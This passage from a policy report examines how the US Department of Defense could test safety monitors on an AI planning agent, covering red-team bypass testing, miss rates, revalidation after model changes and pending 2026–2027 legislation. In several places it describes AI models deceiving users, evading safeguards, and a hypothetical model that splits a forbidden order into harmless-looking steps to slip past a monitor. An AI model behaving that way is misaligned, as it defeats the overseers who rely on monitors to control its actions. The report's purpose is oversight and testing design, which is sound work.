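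**Adaptive testing.** The independent team should know how the monitor works and should not include the supplier's staff or the people who wrote the 93 violations. Since red-teaming doesn't produce a detection rate, the assurance case should record the team's findings along with its hours, skills and access. If the team finds a bypass, the supplier fixes the monitor, which must go through the first stage again, and the team gets a new budget of hours.

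With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms a year and at most 20 real ones, so officers could easily get into the habit of releasing whatever it blocks. If the monitor catches 98 per cent of harmful actions and officers wrongly release 5 per cent of the ones it catches, 6.9 per cent of harmful actions take effect, which is over the limit. The trial should therefore plant violations at the start of the chain, with officers working at real tempo, and count the ones that get past both the monitor and the officer.

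**Limited fielding.** One headquarters uses the agent for low-risk orders while officers check every action. At a minute per action, checking takes about nine hours a day for 55 days. At the assumed rate of one harmful attempt per 10,000 actions, the period should produce about three, too few to measure the detection rate again. Seven or more would be a warning that the threshold rests on a wrong assumption, because the assumed rate would produce that many only about 3 per cent of the time.

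A clean record at this stage can make an agent look safer than it is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines rules that give an agent more freedom after ten approvals in a row. Ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9 per cent. Moreover, if the reviewer has been rejecting the bad actions, the clean ones reflect the reviewer's judgement rather than the agent's reliability. The headquarters should therefore log every action that officers reject and whether the monitor also flagged it.

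### When approval ends

Assurance cases traditionally assume that a system and its evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). AI agents weaken all of these assumptions, so the case should list the events that invalidate it. For the monitor, the list might be:

| Event | What the buyer repeats |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent's language model | Every stage, with violations that the new model produces and an independent team that concentrates on what has changed |
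| New version of the monitor | Every stage |
| New tools, or other agents to work with | The first three stages, with violations that use them |
| New mission | The threshold, then every stage that the new work affects |
| Much heavier use | The threshold, and the first stage if the limit has fallen |
| A harmful action gets past the monitor in service | The headquarters suspends the agent's power to send orders and investigates |
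| Twelve months pass | A review of the whole case |

Heavier use is easy to overlook because the software does not change. If the headquarters triples its use of the agent, it can expect 60 harmful attempts a year, and the monitor must miss no more than 1.7 per cent of them. The original 93 violations are too few to show that it meets this limit. Testers would need 179 without a miss.

An agent's accumulated memory can also change its behaviour between versions. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving it a sample of the real inputs. If its behaviour starts to differ from the fielded agent's, the buyer knows that the old evidence may no longer apply. They also suggest borrowing change control plans from medical device regulation, in which a regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. That approach might suit correcting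 a place name in one of the monitor's rules, but it is unlikely to suit a new language model.

If there is no agreed threshold for how large a difference should end approval, the buyer can at least name the person who will decide and set a date when approval lapses if that person has not decided.

### Two published proposals

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommends testing both whether a model deceives or evades its users and whether the controls around it would limit the harm. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates before testing and write them into the test and evaluation master plan so that the rates affect procurement. The plan is a sensible place for these rates because DOT&E's *TEMP Guidebook 3.1a* describes it as the program manager's main tool for planning and managing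 tests.

The memorandum also recommends putting the rates into prototype agreements, the flexible contracts that DoD used with four AI companies in 2025. These agreements contain success metrics, and an official decides whether the supplier has met them before DoD awards a follow-on production contract. A supplier whose monitor failed could therefore lose the larger contract. DoD could add the rates to these agreements without waiting for new policy.

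Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that researchers cannot yet identify a precise threshold for deceptive behaviour, and would use the rates to rule out clearly intolerable results. The lack of a threshold is a serious limit for tests of a model, because nobody knows how to convert behaviour in a test into harm in service. It matters less for a control, because a buyer can derive the permitted miss rate from the mission. The proposal is therefore probably most useful for controls, provided the metrics are exact. Success metrics can include subjective measures, and an official under pressure could decide that a supplier has met a vague one. A metric such as "at most one miss in 93 violations written by an independent team" leaves less room for interpretation. Apollo Research carries out evaluations itself, so it has an interest in making them compulsory, but that does not weaken the contractual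 idea.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed a score for how well a military agent understands its instructions. Operators write realistic instructions and record what each one means. A red team adds misleading context, such as false intelligence reports. Evaluators then compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning and give each instruction a distance, d, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The score is one minus the average distance:

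score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

The procurement agency sets the minimum score for deployment. Recording the intended meaning beforehand is a good idea because it stops evaluators from excusing a strange interpretation afterwards. The average score, however, is a poor basis for acceptance. An agent scores 0.95 whether it misreads each of 100 instructions slightly, by 0.05, or understands 95 perfectly and gets the other five completely wrong. Sahoo's dashboard raises an alert only below 0.7, so an agent could completely misread 30 of 100 instructions without triggering one.

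Sahoo demonstrates the wider framework with an invented drone mission and acknowledges that the measures need to be calibrated with real data. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two meanings. Until there is, a buyer could define a serious misreading in plain words, count how many occur and apply the same kind of pass mark as for the monitor.

### Fitting the tests into 30 days

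DoD's January 2026 strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of public release. A headquarters buying a monitor for the first time probably can't finish five stages of testing that quickly, because it takes time to write 93 independent violations and find out how often the agent attempts something harmful. But it can do most of that work before a supplier releases a new model, and each later release needs much less work.

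When only the agent's language model changes, the schedule might look like this:

| Days | Work | What saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Monitor alone | Software replays stored violations and collects new ones from the new model overnight |
| 3–8 | Monitor in the system | Scripts plant the failures and force the outages |
| 5–16 | Independent team | The team already knows the monitor and concentrates on what has changed |
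| 17–21 | Officers at real tempo | Ten officers each work one shift with about six planted violations |
| 22–24 | Decision | Staff update the existing assurance case |
| 25 onwards | Limited fielding | The headquarters gets some use from the model during the test |

Starting limited fielding on day 25 would arguably meet the deadline, but the schedule has no room for a major repair. If the monitor fails, the headquarters can keep using the older approved model while the supplier fixes the problem, which delays the improvement by a few weeks.

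Kapusta and colleagues designed their process so that programs could reuse existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents instead of repeating the tests behind them. Similarly, another headquarters' results for the same version of the monitor could replace much of the first stage, but the trial with officers would still be necessary because their workload and procedures differ between headquarters. *JSP 936 Part 1* requires the person responsible for the risk to have information on an existing model's assumptions and known errors before reusing it, and this rule is sensible for monitors too.

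Automation can also weaken the evidence. A language model can write 93 violations in minutes, but they may be variations on a few ideas and therefore far from independent. Language models can also be unreliable at scoring the results. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the models' verdicts changed when testers merely reworded the scoring instructions. Testers of an action monitor can mostly avoid this problem, because the system's own log shows whether a forbidden action took effect.

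## Laws and rules proposed to close the gaps

A program office can set pass marks for its own monitor, but it cannot make other offices do the same. DoD can also waive or rewrite any testing rule that is only department policy. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several laws that would make DoD test its AI systems and record their failures. None of the main proposals clearly requires a measured result for each control.

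### The fiscal 2026 act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year and often uses it to set policy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Two of these provisions could affect how DoD tests AI safety controls.

Section 1533 orders DoD to form a team, led by the CDAO, to write a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for judging future models and match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use. The deadlines are long:

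| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Form the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name leads for specialised areas |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems |

If a supplier released a new model every two months, it would release nine between the passage of the act and the deadline for the framework. The act also leaves the performance standards to DoD. Basumallik and colleagues consider this understandable, since standards written into law can quickly become outdated and are hard to change.

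A "major" system is one with at least 500 DoD users a year. An email assistant would easily qualify, but a planning agent used at one headquarters might not, although its mistakes could do far more harm. How far the framework applies to smaller systems is unclear.

Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. By 31 January 2027 it must send Congress a report that includes a policy for evaluating such systems and a strategy for guardrails that keep appropriate decisions with people. The committee has no budget or staff of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due.

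DoD had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June, but the act does not require an announcement, so DoD may have met the deadline. The assessment team's progress is also hard to follow from outside, because DoD need not publish the briefings it must give the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone.

### The fiscal 2027 act

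The House and Senate armed services committees approved separate versions of the next act in June 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. The objections were mainly to the war in Iran, not to the AI provisions.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the House bill and its own. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled all their differences. The act was not yet law, so the committee provisions described below could still be changed or dropped.

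Some testing provisions did reach the December text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing pathway for certain programs, and DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The provision on annual reports may be a response to DOT&E removing its public reports from its website.

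#### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate committee took most of its text on autonomous weapons and AI from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text encourages DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology and turns much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It also requires fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets.

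The Coons and Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would require two reviews, one before prototyping or formal development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would carry out both, consulting the Vice Chairman on the second. The bill would give the reviews the force of law but reduce the number of officials who can stop a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 requires three to approve at each stage. The Under Secretary already oversees AI policy, developmental test policy and the board that waives requirements.

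The bill is stronger on testing. DOT&E would have to ensure that each covered system works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, whichever acquisition pathway the system uses and whether or not it is on DOT&E's oversight list. After initial operational testing, DOT&E would direct tests of any further changes to confirm that they have not degraded "critical safety features". Like the directive, the bill does not define those features.

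It is also unclear whether the bill covers the planning agent. Its review and testing rules apply to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, and the agent would fall into the higher of the bill's two risk levels because its failure could severely affect a mission. But the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program office could cite that exemption to avoid the tests.

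Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier replaces the language model but keeps the same interface, the office might treat the result as a variant. The duty to test changes would still apply, but the new model might not need the senior review.

#### The House provisions

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, approaches AI through three provisions.

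Section 1512 would write into law the aim of deploying new AI within 30 days of public release. It applies to shared platforms such as GenAI.mil, not to software for a single program. DoD would have to include adversarial testing in its security checks, keep a record of each system's version history and follow all existing test rules. But the required metrics cover only how long evaluation, authorisation, deployment and updates take, so an office could meet them all without knowing whether its filter still works.

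Section 1513 would give DoD a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new rules would have to cover AI that influences decisions on the use of force, including systems for "operational planning" and target recommendation. This would close a large gap, because the directive does not currently cover a target-recommendation tool on a headquarters laptop. The new rules would probably cover the planning agent when it moves ammunition for an attack, but its routine fuel deliveries might not count as decisions on the use of force.

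The draft's summary describes rules for "rapid revalidation" after a change, but the provision itself calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" a system after a material change to its software, models or data. An office could field a system quickly by skipping revalidation, so if Congress wants revalidation, it should use that word in the law.

Section 1501 would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include cases in which a system operates outside approved guardrails or could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so the program would cover near misses. For the most serious reports, DoD would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system.

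### S. 4656 and reports from suppliers

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 2 June. The bill would require tests and written approval from a senior official before DoD could deploy a "high-consequence" application. The Secretary would have to give this label to autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. Mission-critical logistics is in the bill's definition but not in its list of compulsory categories, so the Secretary would decide whether the planning agent qualified. The bill would also prohibit autonomous weapons, except for certain defensive systems.

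The most unusual part would require suppliers of frontier models, meaning models the Secretary designates as significant for national security, to report security and safety problems. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model or tampering with its safety filters and monitoring systems, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, unauthorised actions and evading safeguards.

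Suppose the supplier's engineers discover that a new model can split a forbidden order into steps that each look harmless to a monitor. Today the headquarters would learn of this only if its contract required a report or the supplier volunteered one. Under S. 4656, the supplier would report it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the department would pass the report to the contracting officer, who could ask for new tests.

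The reporting duty applies only to behaviour that the company has not already disclosed, so a general warning that a model sometimes evades safeguards might exempt many later cases. It also applies only to companies that supply frontier models, which may exclude a small firm that sells only the monitor. Suppliers also cannot report failures on systems they have no access to. Anthropic could not see how DoD used Claude on DoD's own systems, so DoD would have to find many of the failures on such systems itself. The bill would require DoD to notify Congress of those failures too.

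A later bill by Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks uses similar deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would require companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose past evasions of safeguards and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Gillibrand argued that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks was more concerned about insider threats and foreign theft. This kind of provision is more likely to pass because senators with different concerns support the same reporting requirements.

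### The proposals compared

The table compares the main proposals as their sponsors or committees drafted them.

| | Coons and Reed bill | House draft of May 2026 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with a possible exemption for non-weapons | Weapons, and AI that influences the use of force; incident reports cover all DoD AI | Uses that the Secretary designates as high-consequence |
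| Must DoD test controls? | Yes for "critical safety features", which it does not define | Policies must cover overrides and testing, but not a separate test of each control | It must test the system and have override procedures |
| Who tests? | DOT&E ensures that testing happens | DoD decides | DoD decides; a senior official confirms completion |
| Who may waive? | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for the updated legal review | DoD policy would set the terms for conditional or temporary use | The Secretary may delay notice to Congress in extraordinary circumstances |
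| What is reported, and to whom? | An annual report to Congress; the Senate committee added a repository of failures and near misses | Incidents and vulnerabilities to a designated official, with yearly totals to Congress | Supplier incidents to the Under Secretary, then to Congress |
| What follows an update? | Tests of the change; similar variants keep their approval | Procedures for rapid fielding | Continuous monitoring, with no express retest in the approval rules |

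Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would keep the three-person review before development. It would also hold weapons to DoD's AI principles and implementation plan as they stood on 1 January 2025, before Hegseth changed the meaning of Responsible AI. The bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link from selecting and attacking a new target by itself. Testers could check that rule directly, so it is more useful to them than a general call for human judgement.

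### A duty to test each control

Congress could require program offices to list a system's controls and, for each control that blocks or flags actions, record a detection rate, a false alarm rate and the software version. Shutdown commands and overrides would need other measures, such as the time they take to work. Pistillo and Stix support a similar requirement, and the Coons and Reed bill would impose part of it through its rule on critical safety features.

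Testing the planning agent's monitor, for example, would take roughly 1,066 hours and cost about $160,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. This estimate assumes that engineers spend two hours writing each of 93 violations and 100 hours scripting faults and outages, an independent team spends 200 hours attacking the monitor, ten officers each work an eight-hour shift, and staff spend 500 hours checking actions during limited fielding. The cost is very small compared with a $200 million agreement but could exceed the price of a simple filter. In the schedule for a model update, the tests and the decision took 24 of the 30 days.

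Program offices could reasonably object that a uniform duty would waste effort on harmless systems. An email assistant's filter, for example, does not need 200 hours of test attacks. Congress could limit the full duty to systems whose failure could kill someone or stop a mission, and let offices reuse results for an unchanged control. It could also require each office to set its own pass mark, which would avoid writing a number into law that later becomes outdated. Offices might then choose easy pass marks, though they would have to record them in writing.

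### Independent testers

The Senate committee and the Coons and Reed bill both rely on DOT&E, which has less reason to overlook a weak monitor because it does not depend on a program's success.

But DOT&E had only 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If the office spent 200 hours attacking the controls of each of DoD's 378 AI use cases, the work would take 75,600 hours, or about 42 people for a year. That would leave almost nobody to test ships and aircraft. Every program would have to wait its turn, and some would probably find ways around the queue.

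DOT&E doesn't have to run all the tests itself. If one use case in ten were dangerous enough to need its own red team, the same work would take about four people. For the other use cases, DOT&E could check plans and sample results while the services' test agencies did the testing. Congress would still have to pay for those people, because a new legal duty without funding could leave DOT&E approving more tests than it has time to review.

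### Access and change notices in contracts

A contract could give testers the agent's unfiltered text, let them switch controls off on a test copy, and require the supplier to give notice before changing a model, filter or monitor. GAO's findings support early access for testers, and the White House's June memorandum supports notice of material changes.

The bills focus on reporting after something goes wrong. S. 4656 would add reporting clauses to new contracts within 30 days and to existing ones within 90. The House bill's incident program would need a way to obtain logs and model information for an investigation, but neither provision clearly gives testers the same access before an incident.

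Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, as described by Basumallik and colleagues, requires DoD to develop security standards for AI contractors and apply them by amending its procurement rules or taking similar action. DoD could probably add test access to the same contract clauses, at least for security tests, without another law. Lawyers would need to draft the terms only once, but suppliers would charge for test copies on every contract.

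Suppliers have good reasons to resist giving testers access. It could expose trade secrets, and a company might lose business if a rival learned where its model fails. Small firms might not bid. However, testers could work with much less than the full model. They need only the text before and after a filter to measure it, and the supplier could provide both by hosting a secure test copy. Notices should cover changes that could alter the model's behaviour, since a notice for every spelling correction would make the important ones easy to miss.

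Notice of supplier changes also creates work for the buyer. In the planning agent's schedule, rerunning just the monitor tests took four days. If the supplier changed its filter every week and the office spent four days retesting each time, testers would spend more than half their time on reruns. A contract could require the supplier to group minor changes into a monthly release.

### Reports of control failures

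Incident reporting has the widest support. The Senate committee wants a repository of failures and near misses, the House draft includes an incident program, and both of Gillibrand's bills would require suppliers to report incidents.

The number of reports depends on what counts as reportable. The planning agent attempts about 20 harmful actions a year, and its monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms. If all 378 use cases behaved the same way, reporting every alarm would produce more than 750,000 reports a year, too many to read. Reporting every harmful attempt would produce about 7,560. At two hours each, those would take about eight full-time staff.

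DoD could further reduce the number of full reports by requiring them only when an action gets past at least one control, and monthly counts of the other actions. It should also collect the number of actions each system took, because Congress could not calculate failure rates from the yearly totals alone that it would receive under the House Armed Services Committee draft.

Staff may not report mistakes if they expect blame, and a collection of known weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy. The House draft addresses both problems by protecting people who report in good faith from punishment based on the report alone, and by allowing a classified annex to the annual report. Staff still can't report a mistake that nobody notices, so reports can supplement planted faults but not replace them.

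### Limits on waivers

DoD's "Barrier Removal Board" could not waive a testing duty that Congress wrote into law unless the law allowed waivers. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and DoD's legal obligations.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act already requires DoD to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver under Directive 3000.09. The unclassified notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The planning agent falls outside the directive, so waiving the agent's tests would not trigger a notice.

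A notice after the event takes a few hours of staff time, but advance notice can also delay deployment. S. 4656 would require DoD to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence application, with a summary of the tests. If testing finished on day 24, deployment would have to wait until day 39. The rule covers only the first deployment in each category, so an update to an existing planning agent would probably not trigger it.

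The main objection to requiring full testing before use is that a unit under attack by a new kind of drone may need a defence that nobody has fully tested, and waiting could kill more people than an imperfect weapon would. The law should allow waivers in such cases, but it could require the official who signs one to list the untested controls, since an official who cannot name them probably cannot judge the risk. It could also require the official to record what limits apply in the meantime and when the waiver expires.

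### Whether DoD needs new law

DoD can already do nearly all of what these proposals would require. Its test instruction lets program managers and test agencies decide what triggers a new evaluation, its contracts can specify failure rates, and the Secretary can order tests without asking Congress. The assessment framework due in June 2027 could require separate tests of controls. On this view, another law would mostly add paperwork, delay useful systems and write today's assumptions into law while the technology changes every few months.

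Duplication is a danger. The White House memorandum told DoD to review AI procurement within 120 days, while the team under section 1533 has until mid-2027 to finish its framework. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how DoD would coordinate the two. If Congress passed all the reporting provisions unchanged, one incident could require reports to different officials under three sets of definitions.

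DoD's record weakens the argument that its existing powers are enough. By April 2026, it had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. It has given program managers a firm deadline for deploying models but none for testing the controls around them. DoD policy can also change with each Secretary.

A short law could address much of the objection about delay. It could require DoD to record test results for the controls on its most dangerous systems, explain any waiver, and log failures in one place. DoD would still choose the test methods and pass marks. If the 2027 framework already required those records and DoD followed it, Congress would have much less to add.
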